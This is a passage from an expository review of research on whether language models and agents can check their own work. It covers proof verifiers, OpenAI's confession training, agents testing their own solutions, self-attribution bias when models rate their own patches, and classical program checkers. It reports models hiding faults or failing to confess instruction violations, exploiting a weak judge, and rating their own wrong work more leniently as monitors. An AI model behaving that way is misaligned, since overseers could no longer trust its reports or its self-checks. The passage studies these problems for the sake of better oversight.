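A monitor can therefore be strict even if it shares every weight with the producer. At first, the two did not share a standard for judging proofs. The monitor's standard came from experts who had judged the proofs independently, and training built it into the weights.

In the last two rounds, the models supplied all the new labels. If repeated checks found no valid fault in a proof, the software labelled the proof correct. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgments. But if the verifier cannot detect some kind of fault, this procedure labels proofs with that fault as correct and trains the next verifier on them. The paper also reports that proofs improved over as many as eight rounds of self-review, but the final verifier scored that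 test too, so the same worry applies. The competition results are more convincing because people graded them.

A model that writes proofs well isn't necessarily good at judging them. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 888 university-level proofs that experts had already assessed. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73% of the invalid proofs but also 21% of the valid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 38% of the invalid proofs and 4% of the valid ones. The share of invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 caught fell to 55% when its reasons also had to match the experts'.

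These proofs came from various models, so the test doesn't measure self-review, but it shows that a model can miss kinds of errors it seldom makes. Structural errors, such as an incomplete argument, accounted for 2% of GPT-5.5's own failed proofs but 22% of the invalid proofs it accepted. On 31 problems that tested both skills, the models that wrote better proofs also tended to reject more invalid ones (a correlation of 0.78). But some of these models also rejected many valid proofs, and the correlation between proof-writing and overall skill at judging was only 0.21.

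### Rewarding confessions

A model may also detect a fault in its answer and not mention it, since ordinary training rewards answers that look good. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a report on request after its answer. In the report, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer.

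In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, the model wrote that it had tried to alternate the lengths and failed.

OpenAI reports a "false negative" rate of 4.4%, averaged over tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. This is the probability, across all trials, that the model broke an instruction and didn't confess, not the share of violations it failed to confess. If the model broke instructions on half of the trials, it failed to confess about 9% of its violations, but if it broke them on a fifth, it failed to confess 22%. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give an average for how often the model broke instructions.

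When the model failed to confess, the cause was almost always an ambiguous instruction or an error it hadn't noticed. The training therefore seems mostly to make the model more willing to report faults. In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge that the model could fool. The model's answers got worse as it learned to exploit the judge, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it confessed to nearly all its violations. A model that has exploited a judge has the evidence in its own answer and reasoning. Rewarding honesty does not supply such evidence where it is missing, as it may be when a model has miscounted or relied on a false belief.

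### Agents that test their own work

The most detailed measurements of self-review in 2026 come from *agents*, models that carry out long tasks by issuing commands to a computer and reading the results. An agent can check its work by running a program or a test as well as by rereading. In one task, an agent had to complete a proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n* in Coq, a language in which software can check proofs. Its first version looked finished, but the software rejected it and showed which line was wrong. The agent fixed the line and checked the proof again.

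Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents on 89 tasks of this kind. Three language models read the record of each run and marked the point where the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then rebuilt the state of the computer at that point and ran the official test, which the agent never saw. This let them compare the agent's first round of checks with the test result.

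The agents checked their solutions in 99.5% of cases. The checks exposed 61% of the wrong solutions and raised false alarms on at most 10% of the right ones. At these rates, passing a check multiplies the odds that a solution is right by about 2.3. Because only 32% of first solutions were right, a solution that passed was still right just 52% of the time. When a check exposed an error, the agent ended with a correct solution in 49% of cases.

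The 61% figure may make the agents look better than they are, because Luo and colleagues counted an error as exposed if a check's output clearly showed it, even when the agent at first overlooked it.

| Model | First solutions right | Wrong solutions exposed | Exposed errors repaired | Final solutions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 24% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 71% | 78% |
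| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 75% | 79% |

The stronger models' checks exposed a smaller share of their errors, probably because the errors that remain in a good solution are harder to find. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* proposes the same explanation for a similar result, where the most accurate of three models corrected only 17% of its errors, though it made only 30. The stronger models made up for finding a smaller share by repairing far more of the errors they found. GPT-5.5 gained 29 points between its first and final solutions. Roughly 19 of those points came from errors that the first round of checks exposed, so the model must have found others later.

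Luo and colleagues then trained three smaller models to check their work. Each one wrote a first solution, a stronger model tested and repaired it, and the smaller model learned from that continuation. This raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points. Accuracy was 4 to 9 points lower when the smaller models learned instead from the stronger model's complete runs, in which it repaired its own errors. As with SCoRe, practice on a model's own errors worked better than practice on another's. On average, better first solutions accounted for 5.5 points of improvement, and the checking and repair that followed accounted for 7.2.

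These agents succeeded partly because the computer gave them evidence they couldn't have produced by rereading. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs by various agents, in which human annotators had marked the first mistake. Two language models judged from the agent's later reasoning whether it ever acknowledged that mistake. Of the runs with a mistake, the agent never acknowledged it in 38.5% and failed to complete the task in 69.5%. When agents did notice a mistake, it was usually because the computer had reported an error. When nothing was visibly broken, they noticed the mistake in only about one run in seven.

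Whether agents needed to notice a mistake also depended on the kind of feedback they received. In software engineering, the agents overlooked the first mistake in their reasoning in 76% of cases, yet they completed 72% of these tasks because failing tests led them to a fix. In other command-line tasks, agents usually noticed that something had gone wrong but completed only 19% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the tests, which expose an error and confirm when the agent has fixed it. The tasks also differed in difficulty and other ways, so feedback may not explain the whole gap.

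## How apparent authorship changes what is noticed

An agent usually rereads its work in the same conversation where it did the work, so the context shows that the work is its own. That alone might change which errors it catches. Researchers have tested this by giving people and language models the same material under different apparent authors. In most of these comparisons, errors were easier to catch when they seemed to be someone else's, but the experiments often changed other things besides the apparent author.

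### People judging their own work

People detect more errors in other people's speech than in their own, according to Gauvin and Hartsuiker. The balance between errors of meaning and errors of form is about the same in both cases, which suggests that similar mechanisms detect them. But speakers have to plan their next words while monitoring their last ones, so they may miss more errors because they are busy rather than because the errors are their own.

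In a 2010 experiment by the psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump, skilled typists typed words while a computer sometimes inserted an error into a correct word on the screen and sometimes corrected a real error. When asked, the typists tended to take the blame for inserted errors and the credit for corrected ones. But they slowed down after real errors, including those the computer had corrected, and not after inserted ones.

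The typists' explicit judgments therefore relied on the screen, much as the speakers in Lind and colleagues' study relied on the word in their headphones. The slowing must have come from an error-monitoring process that used other evidence, such as the keystrokes. Typists also slow down around errors when they can't see their text.

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) studied faulty arguments rather than slips of the finger, which are easy to recognise once someone points them out. They gave 237 people five short logic problems, each with five possible answers, and asked them to choose an answer and explain it. The participants then saw each problem again with a reminder of their own answer, plus an answer and argument from "another participant", and could change their minds. On the fourth problem, the researchers presented each participant's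 own answer and argument as the other participant's, and told the participant they had chosen a different answer.

Among participants who didn't notice the switch, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones. If we treat these as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, passing this check multiplied the odds that an argument was right by about 1.7.

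A second experiment, with 174 people, also measured how well participants checked their arguments while producing them. They first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then had to justify it and could change it. Those who later missed the switch changed 20% of their wrong answers and 24% of their right ones at this stage, so producing an argument didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the same people took their own arguments for someone else's, they rejected 69% of the arguments for wrong answers and 43% of the arguments for right ones.

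About half of the participants in each experiment said they had noticed the switch, and the researchers excluded them from these figures. In the first experiment, 64% of participants who had answered correctly noticed it, compared with 41% of those who had answered wrongly. Discover Magazine's article on the study, *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, points out that the remaining participants may not have paid much attention to the problems or to their own answers.

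Switching the apparent author also made people disagree with the argument, since they now believed they had chosen a different answer. Trouche and colleagues expected disagreement to make people more careful, and they designed the experiment to resemble an ordinary debate. Anyone who had answered wrongly also now saw the right answer, presented as their own. They could compare their faulty argument with it, which they couldn't do when they wrote the argument. The experiments show that people can find faults in arguments they recently accepted, but they don't show that changing the apparent author is enough to make this happen.

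### The same error in two turns

Researchers can change a text's apparent author more cleanly with a language model, by moving the text from one turn to another. Tsui did this with three sets of tasks. The planted sum of 1 and 1 comes from a set of 286 trivial tasks. Another 1,313 were solutions to school mathematics problems into which GPT-4.1 had introduced an error, and 448 were faulty solutions that models had actually written to harder problems. Tsui placed each error either in the user's turn or in the model's own turn and recorded how often the model went on to reach the right answer.

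The *self-correction blind spot* compares the two rates:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the user's turn})}$$

On the trivial tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's turn and 42.7% of the time when it was in its own. Its blind spot was 1 − 0.427/0.997, or about 0.57. A value of 0 means the position of the error makes no difference, and 1 means the model never recovers from an error in its own turn.

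The main test covered 14 models with public weights, none running as a reasoning model, and their average blind spot was 64.5%. The table gives their average accuracy, including in two conditions where Tsui added a single word after the error in the model's turn.

| Position of the error | Trivial tasks | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's turn | 91% | 88% | 62% |
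| Model's turn | 50% | 18% | 20% |
| Model's turn, followed by "Wait" | 96% | 80% | 50% |
| Model's turn, followed by "But" | 92% | 61% | 43% |

Individual models differ widely from these averages. On the trivial tasks, when the error was in the model's own turn, Llama 4 Scout reached the right answer 98% of the time, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, did so 0.4% of the time. The blind spot is also a ratio, so it can be large even when the gap in accuracy is small. On the harder mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was right 18.1% of the time when the error was in the user's turn and 2.0% when it was in its own, which gives a blind spot of 0.89 from a gap of 16 percentage points.

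The text that usually follows also differs between the two positions. After a wrong answer in the user's turn, the model starts a new reply, and a reply to a wrong answer often begins by correcting it. In the model's turn, the same words look like a finished answer, after which a turn usually ends. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the role from the position in the turn, so he describes the results as an effect of conversational role rather than authorship.

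### Restoring the correction

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "Wait" contains no information about the problem, so the models must already have had the knowledge to correct most of these errors. But every answer in the test was wrong, so the improvement doesn't show that the models could tell wrong answers from right ones. "Wait" might make a model abandon a correct answer, as requests for a review did in the experiments by Huang and colleagues.

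Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples used in post-training. In five collections of ordinary example conversations, the median response contained none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" or "Hold on". In two collections of text written by reasoning models, the median response contained 30 and 170 of these words. People who write or choose example answers prefer polished ones, so ordinary example conversations rarely include a reply that starts with an error and then corrects it.

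To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. The blind spot fell by 76.0% on average. On school mathematics, accuracy after an error in the model's own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Fewer than 2% of the examples were about mathematics, so the model probably learned to correct itself in general rather than to do arithmetic better.

Part of the fall in the blind spot came from the model getting worse at the trivial tasks when the error was in the user's turn. Training lowered its accuracy there from 79.7% to 67.8%, which by itself reduces the blind spot ratio. The blind spot on these tasks fell from 0.83 to 0.09, but it would have fallen only to 0.22 if accuracy on the user's errors had stayed the same. The result also concerns planted errors, whereas the earlier attempts to teach self-review by imitation mostly failed on errors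 the models made themselves.

Tsui then looked for the blind spot in the residual stream. For each school mathematics problem, Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of the error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's. The average difference between the two gave a direction that distinguishes the turns. Subtracting a multiple of this direction should make the model's internal representation of an error in its own turn more like that of an error in the user's.

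In Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting three times the direction at layer 13 raised accuracy on school mathematics from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random direction of the same size left accuracy at 1.9%, and the opposite direction reduced it to zero. In Qwen2.5-7B, a stronger intervention raised accuracy from 19.0% to 60.8%. The intervention also helped on most other tasks, though not on Qwen's trivial ones, where the blind spot was already small. Both models remained less accurate than when the errors were in the user's turn (65.2% for Llama and 89.5% for Qwen).

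The intervention shows that the models' representation of whose turn it is affects whether they correct an error. With a strong intervention, Llama occasionally wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn before making a correction, as if it were replying to a user. "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, so it must work some other way. Perhaps it makes a correction the most likely continuation, regardless of who wrote the error.

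### Correcting an error and mentioning it

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the role label. They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in an agent's written thoughts and kept only the problems where the agent continued without correcting it. They then asked the agent to audit its reasoning, in some conditions after repeating the claim word for word in a user message, a calculator's output, or a system message labelled as memory.

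The study tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. In 10 of these combinations, at least one of the outside labels significantly increased how often the agent explicitly rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the false arithmetic when it appeared only in the model's own thoughts, but rejected it 87% of the time when it also appeared as a memory.

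Repeating a claim draws attention to it, so Chen and colleagues also repeated it inside the agent's own thoughts, which made no significant difference. With Qwen2.5-72B, they then added the label in stages. The model rejected the claim 17% of the time in its original place, 33% when a copy appeared in brackets, 40% when the copy had tags but no role, and 70% when it appeared as a memory in a system message. Setting the claim apart from the surrounding text therefore accounted for a little under half of the increase, and the role label accounted for the rest.

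Chen and colleagues conclude that the failure to self-correct is largely an artefact of the role label. Their measure doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because it counts only explicit rejections. Agents often recomputed the value correctly without mentioning that the earlier one was wrong, and these cases counted as failures. The labels had no significant effect on the agents' final answers. The experiment shows that role labels change what an agent reports, which matters to anyone who relies on the agent to flag its errors. It provides much less evidence about whether the agent used the right value. In Tsui's experiments, by contrast, the models usually ended with the wrong answer.

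### Errors that the model made itself

Someone other than the model wrote most of the errors in these experiments, and for the model they resemble slips. One such error might be "1 + 1 = 3", which a model that can add 1 and 1 would almost never write. The model's own errors also include mistakes, which come from false beliefs, and moving a mistake to the user's turn doesn't correct the belief behind it.

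Tsui therefore collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected in their answers to mathematical and factual questions, and presented them to the same models in the user's turn. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. As Tsui cautions, the 64.5% average thus describes the controlled test and does not estimate how often models overlook their own errors in practice.

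Tsui treats the lower figures as a minimum for the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. In the remaining cases, a model may have lacked that knowledge, or it may have detected the error but been unable to solve the problem. Even the minimum may be slightly too high, because a model that fails a question once sometimes gets it right on another try without detecting any error. Asking the same questions again without showing the errors would have measured how often this happens.

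### Grading a finished answer

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to grade their work instead of correcting it. A model received a real problem report from a software project and the relevant files, and wrote a patch, a set of changes meant to fix the problem. It then rated, on a ten-point scale, how likely the patch was to be correct. The project's tests, which the model didn't see, determined whether the patch worked. The researchers chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common.

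They collected the rating in three ways. In a fresh context, the model received the problem and the patch in a user message, with no sign that it had written the patch. In the previous-turn format, the patch appeared in the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply.

| Where the model rated its own patch | AUROC |
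|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 |
| After a previous turn | 0.92 |
| Within the same turn | 0.89 |

In a fresh context, the model rated a random wrong patch above a random correct one about 1% of the time. This rose to 8% after a previous turn and 11% within the same turn. The weights and patches were the same, so the difference came from the conversation.

The AUROC fell because the ratings of wrong patches rose more than the ratings of right ones. A model might reasonably rate its own work somewhat higher, as people in Fleming and Daw's theory treat their own choice as evidence, but adding the same amount to every rating would have left the AUROC unchanged.

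The format alone doesn't explain the result either. When a monitor rated patches from a different model, placing them in its own previous turn left the AUROC at 0.99. The paper is inconsistent about which models these were. One passage names Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor, while the caption to the same results describes GPT-5 rating its own code and Claude rating GPT-5's. In the paper's comparison of many pairs of models, however, the ratings usually rose most when a model judged its own patches.

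Khullar and colleagues infer that the models recognise their own answers, but they don't identify how. The models may use the comparison that Lindsey proposed to explain how models disown inserted words. A patch in the model's turn would pass that comparison if it matched what the model would have written, whether or not the patch works. Another model's patch would be less likely to pass.

Telling the model who had written the patch had little effect. In a fresh context, average ratings differed by no more than about half a point between prompts that attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. The models were rating the code's risk, not its correctness. If the same holds for correctness, the bias comes from the structure of the conversation and not from the model's belief that it wrote the patch, at least to the extent that a sentence in the prompt can create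 that belief.

An AUROC of 0.99 is very high for judging code without running it. None of the detectors in the *OpenHalDet* comparison described earlier scored above 0.68 on code with Qwen3-14B. The wrong patches in this test may have been unusually easy to recognise, so the size of the drop may not carry over to harder ones. The result still matters because developers often test a monitor on a fixed collection of other models' work. In this experiment, such a test would have given a score of 0.99 for a monitor that scored 0.92 on its own work.

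The fresh-context score of 0.99 is also compatible with Tsui's finding that models corrected at most 10.8% of their own errors when those errors appeared in a user's turn, because the tasks and models differed. Tsui's models had to find the right answer to a question they had already failed, whereas Khullar's only had to rate wrong patches lower than right ones. Tsui's models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, were also far weaker than GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.

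### Why reasoning helped in one experiment and not the other

In Tsui's experiments, reasoning models had a small blind spot, and sometimes a negative one, meaning that they did slightly better when the error was in their own turn. The clearest comparison comes from Qwen3-14B, which can run with or without a reasoning phase using the same weights. When the error was in the model's own turn, its accuracy averaged 12% without reasoning and 84% with it across the three sets of tasks. Adding "Wait" in the mode without reasoning raised accuracy to 87%.

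Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Before any labels were changed, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, a reasoning model, explicitly rejected false claims in its own thoughts 77% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 did so every time in a small test.

But Khullar and colleagues found that giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason didn't consistently reduce its self-attribution bias. This test also used ratings of risk rather than correctness, and it covered only one model. The two findings are compatible because they concern different tasks.

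Tsui's models were still working on an answer, while the model in Khullar's experiment had already submitted its work and had to grade it. Post-training had rewarded Tsui's reasoning models for reaching a right answer, which often requires going back to fix a planted error. They had also learned to write the words that introduce a correction. Training that rewards right answers gives a model practice in fixing errors along the way, but not necessarily in judging a finished answer strictly. DeepSeekMath-V2 graded its own proofs strictly only after training that rewarded accurate grading.

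The errors also differ, because a planted error has never been through the model's own checks. A reasoning model may recheck its patch before submitting it, so the errors that remain are ones those checks didn't catch, and more of the same reasoning may not catch them either. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same model often gave these patches low ratings in a fresh context.

In some cases, the bias weakened as the reasoning got longer. Khullar and colleagues suggest that a long stretch of new text makes the situation less like judging something the model has just written. If so, extra reasoning helps partly because it separates the grade from the patch, which a new conversation does more directly.

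### Starting a new conversation

A fresh context doesn't correct the model's false beliefs, and a different model may share them. A fresh context removes the signs of authorship, but it also shortens the text the model has to process, which may help for unrelated reasons. The experiment on patches is good evidence that a fresh context improves a model's judgment of its own code, but a test closer to everyday reviewing found a much smaller improvement.

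Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. The same model reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions: in the session with the full history, in that session for a second time, in a new session with only the original request and the finished piece, and in a new session with the finished piece alone.

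| Review | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, piece only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| New session, with the request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, once | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Same session, twice | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

F1 is a kind of average of the first two columns that is low if either is low. The new session scored significantly higher than a second review in the original session, but its lead over a single review in that session could be due to chance (p = 0.26). That lead came from raising fewer false alarms, since the new session found slightly fewer of the planted errors.

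An earlier version of the paper also reported a significant advantage over the single review, but Song withdrew that conclusion after checking the records. In one run of the same-session reviews, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file. Song couldn't confirm that those findings came from the model and excluded the run. The records for the other runs don't include the model's raw output either.

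Song also planted the errors, so the model was not reviewing its own mistakes. In Khullar and colleagues' coding test, a model caught another model's errors about as easily when they appeared in its own turn as in a fresh context, so a new session may have had little bias to remove in Song's test. A better test would have the model review errors it had made itself, with the same instructions in both sessions.

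The fresh reviewer also did no better with the original request than without it, although one would expect the request to help it find omissions and misunderstandings. The difference between the two conditions may be noise, and it doesn't justify withholding the request. A reviewer who doesn't know what the user asked for can't tell that a well-written function solves the wrong problem. Khullar and colleagues kept the description of the software problem in their fresh context and removed only the signs of who had written the patch.

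## Checking a result with the same machinery on a different computation

A fresh context removes the history of an answer, but the same weights still do the checking. Changing the computation while keeping the machinery can also make a check more independent, because whatever spoiled the first result may affect the second differently or not at all. For some kinds of arithmetic, there are proofs of how rarely such a check fails, but they rest on conditions that language models mostly don't meet.

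### Moving the digits

A processor does basic arithmetic in a circuit called the arithmetic and logic unit (ALU). If part of the circuit breaks permanently, it makes the same error whenever it gets the same input, so repeating a calculation doesn't reveal the error. Patel and Fung (1982), in *Concurrent Error Detection in ALU's by Recomputing with Shifted Operands*, proposed running the operation a second time on the same circuit with the digits of the inputs shifted. The processor then shifts the result back and compares it with the first.

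An adder might be broken so that its output always has a 0 in the twos place, the second binary digit from the right. The table shows what happens when this adder adds 2 and 4.

| Run | Binary inputs | Correct output | Actual output | Answer to 2 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0010 + 0100 | 0110 | 0100 | 4 |
| Plain repetition | 0010 + 0100 | 0110 | 0100 | 4 |
| Digits moved one place left | 0100 + 1000 | 1100 | 1100 | 0110, or 6 |

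In the shifted run, the digit that the adder lost in the first run passes through the fours place, which works. The mismatch between 4 and 6 reveals the fault but doesn't show which answer is right. Both answers can be wrong. For 3 + 4, the adder gives 5 in the first run and 6 in the shifted run.

This fault lowers the first result by 2 or not at all, and it lowers the shifted result, once moved back, by 1 or not at all, so the two agree only when both are right. But this assumes that only one place is broken. If the fours place also always gave 0, both runs would give 0 for 1 + 1. The method also can't detect a mistake in the design. If an engineer had wired the circuit to subtract instead of add, doubling both inputs would double the wrong answer, and the two runs would match.

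A similar trick got around a flaw in Intel's Pentium processor, which gave wrong answers to certain divisions in the 1990s. Terje Mathisen and Cleve Moler's workaround checked whether a divisor was at risk and, if so, multiplied both numbers by a constant before dividing, which avoided the faulty cases without changing the quotient. Blum and Wasserman (1996), in *Reflections on the Pentium division bug*, suggested building checkers and correctors into hardware and software to guard against such errors at run time.

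### Checking an answer without solving the problem again

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a theory of such checks for software. A *program checker* judges a program's answer to one input, and it may run the same program on other inputs to do so. *Fast Checkers for Cryptography* (Kompella and Adleman, 1991) gives Blum's definition, in which the user chooses a number *k*. If the program is right on every input, the checker must output "correct" with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ. If the program is wrong on the input being checked, the checker must output "buggy" with at least that probability. Either verdict is acceptable if the program is right on this input but wrong on others. These conditions must hold for every possible program.

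A checker could meet the correctness requirements by running a second program that is known to be correct, but this would be useless in practice. Blum's theory therefore requires a checker to be much faster than any program that solves the problem, not counting the time taken by its calls to the program under test. Warmbrand (2003) explains in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* that this speed requirement guarantees the checker is doing something other than solving the problem again.

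Freivalds's test, published in 1977, is a simple example. It checks whether a matrix *C* (a square table of numbers) is the product of two others, *A* and *B*. The checker picks a column **r** of random 0s and 1s and tests whether

$$A(B\mathbf{r}) = C\mathbf{r}$$

Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices *A* and *B* the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications of single numbers. One trial of the test takes at most three million, because it only multiplies matrices by columns.

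Suppose a program makes one error in a small product:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}4&4\\10&9\end{pmatrix}$$

The 9 should be an 8. If **r** is (1, 0), both sides of the test equal (4, 10) and the test misses the error. If **r** is (0, 1), the left side is (4, 8) and the right side is (4, 9), which exposes the error. Two of the four possible columns **r** expose it.

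The test always passes a correct product and misses a wrong one at most half the time. If *C* is wrong, the difference *AB* − *C* has a nonzero entry, say in column *j*. Once the checker has chosen every other digit of **r**, at most one of the two choices for digit *j* can make the row containing that entry, multiplied by **r**, equal zero. The probability that twenty independent trials all miss the error is therefore at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million.

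The proof assumes exact arithmetic, since rounding could make the two sides differ slightly even when *C* is right. It also assumes that the machine multiplies correctly during the test and that the program couldn't predict **r**. The test can't show that *A* and *B* were the right matrices to multiply.

Kompella and Adleman's own checker does call the program again. It checks the remainder when *aᵇ* is divided by *m*, a calculation used in RSA encryption, with the identity

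$$a^b \cdot a^f = a^{b+f}$$

For example, 3⁴ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7, but a faulty program might return 5. The checker picks a random exponent *f*, say 2, and runs the program to get the remainders of 3² and 3⁶. The program correctly returns 2 and 1. But 5 × 2 leaves a remainder of 3, not 1, so at least one of the program's answers must be wrong.

The original error could have passed the check only if the program had also been wrong about 3² or 3⁶, so the checker first makes sure that the program is right for most exponents. It starts with cases small enough to compute directly and uses the program's answers to work up to larger ones.

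### Correcting a program with its own answers

If a program is right on most inputs, its answers to random inputs can even be used to correct its answer to a particular one. Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to do this for several kinds of function. The simplest are *linear* functions, for which *f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*). The inputs must form a finite group, such as the digits 0 to 9 with sums that start again at 0 after 9. To find *f*(*x*) with an unreliable program *P*, the corrector picks a random *r* from the group and computes

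$$P(x+r) - P(r)$$

Let *f* multiply a digit by 3 and keep only the last digit of the result. The program computes *f* correctly for every digit except 4, where it answers 5 instead of 2. Running it on 4 again always gives 5. But if the corrector picks *r* = 7, then *x* + *r* is 4 + 7 = 11, which becomes 1 when only the last digit is kept. The program answers 3 for 1 and 1 for 7, and subtracting the second answer from the first gives 2, which is correct.

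The method works because *x* + *r* is equally likely to be any member of the group, whatever *x* is, so the corrector does not rely on the program's answer to any single input. If the program is wrong on a fraction *e* of inputs, each of the two calls returns a wrong answer with probability *e*, and the chance that at least one does is at most 2*e*. In the example, *e* is 10%, and the corrector is wrong when *r* is 0 or 4, which are two of its ten possible values.

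Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes a wrong answer less likely. If each round fails 20% of the time, a majority of 3 rounds is wrong in about 10% of cases, and a majority of 21 in about 0.1%. This works only if each round is right more than half the time, which the bound guarantees when *e* is below 25%.

Correcting more complicated functions requires a program that is wrong less often. For multiplication, Warmbrand describes a corrector that splits each number into two random parts, uses the program to compute the four products of those parts, and adds them up. If the program is wrong on at most one input in 16, all four products are right at least three-quarters of the time. Reducing the chance of a wrong final answer to one in a million takes 166 rounds, or 664 calls to the program.

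The user also needs some evidence that the program is right on most inputs. One test is to pick random pairs and check whether *P*(*x*) + *P*(*y*) equals *P*(*x* + *y*). But a program that multiplied by 7 instead of 3 would pass this test every time, and the corrector would return its wrong answers unchanged. Random comparisons can remove scattered errors, but detecting a consistent one requires a fact about the function that didn't come from the program. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld therefore add a test that uses such a fact. In the example, increasing the input by 1 must increase the answer by 3, and the program that multiplies by 7 always fails this test.

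The proofs also assume that the program's answer depends only on the current input, not on earlier ones, and that the corrector adds and compares correctly.

In *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024), Erata, Chiu and colleagues use the method to defend against attackers who disrupt a device with voltage glitches while it encrypts data. Their software replaces each vulnerable operation with several randomised versions and takes a majority vote. The abstract reports that this reduced the number of faults "to 95.4%", presumably meaning *by* 95.4%.

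Not every function has a suitable identity, and for decades experts had to find each one by hand. Erata, Paradise and colleagues automated the search in *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024). Their software found identities for 43 of 80 scientific and machine-learning functions, and for 64 when a language model suggested which inputs to try.

### Working backwards from an answer

A language model can check an answer by using it to reconstruct part of the question. For example, a model might wrongly answer 16 when asked how many apples Jane has if she starts with 5 and gets 8 more. The backward question is how many apples Jane started with if she got 8 more and now has 16. The answer is 8, which doesn't match the 5 in the original question. This check would expose the repeated errors that the models studied by Bertolazzi and colleagues missed, because it compares the answer with the question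 instead of with another copy of the same error.

*ReverseMath* (2026) uses backward questions to create new mathematics problems. Its software hides one of a problem's values, and a model has to work it out. The software accepts the new problem only if the model's answer matches. The model can also reject a problem that has several possible answers or gives away the hidden value. Either flaw would also spoil a backward check. If the original question was whether Jane ends up with more than 10 apples, the answer "yes" isn't enough to recover the 5.

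*DV-VLN* (2026) applies the idea to a model that follows directions through a building. Its software samples several possible next steps and asks the model whether each is correct. It also hides a room or landmark in the instructions and asks the model to fill it in, given the proposed step. It then chooses the step that passes the most checks. However, the model also receives descriptions of its surroundings and its earlier movements, so it may guess the landmark without using the proposed step. The software also skips the checks when all the samples agree, so it never checks errors the model makes consistently.

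*LEDOM* (2025) uses a second model, trained to predict text from last word to first, to measure how probable the question is given the answer. An answer that introduces facts missing from the question should score poorly. But an answer that restates the question accurately and then makes an addition error might still score well, since the question would be easy to reconstruct from it.

A model can also solve the problem by a second method. In *ProgCo* (2025), a model writes a program to check its answer, then works out the program's result itself instead of running the code. The checking program may be wrong too, so the model can revise both the answer and the program.

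All these checks depend on how the model understood the question. If Jane *gave away* 8 of her apples and the model read that she got 8, it would answer 13. Working backwards with the same misreading, it would subtract 8 from 13 and recover the 5, so the check would pass.

### Predicting what one's own code will do

Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of a model checking itself with a different computation, in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*. They trained models to predict a program's output by working through it step by step, without running it. The programs were written to solve competition problems, which usually come with a few example inputs and their correct outputs. If the predicted output for an example differs from the correct one, the program or the prediction is wrong.

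In one problem, a program has to determine whether someone could produce a certain text by typing a string of letters and pressing Backspace in place of some of them. The model's first program didn't account for pressing Backspace when there was nothing to delete. The model predicted that this program would answer "no" to all four parts of an example, but the correct answers were yes, no, no and yes. The model then found the omission, fixed the program and predicted the right output for the new version.

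To train the models, the researchers recorded line by line what real programs did and had another model turn the records into explanations in ordinary language. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct predictions. The table shows how often the models correctly predicted program outputs on two sets of problems. The models trained for both tasks predicted the outputs of their own programs.

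| Model | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's CWM, as released | 57.7% | 68.6% |
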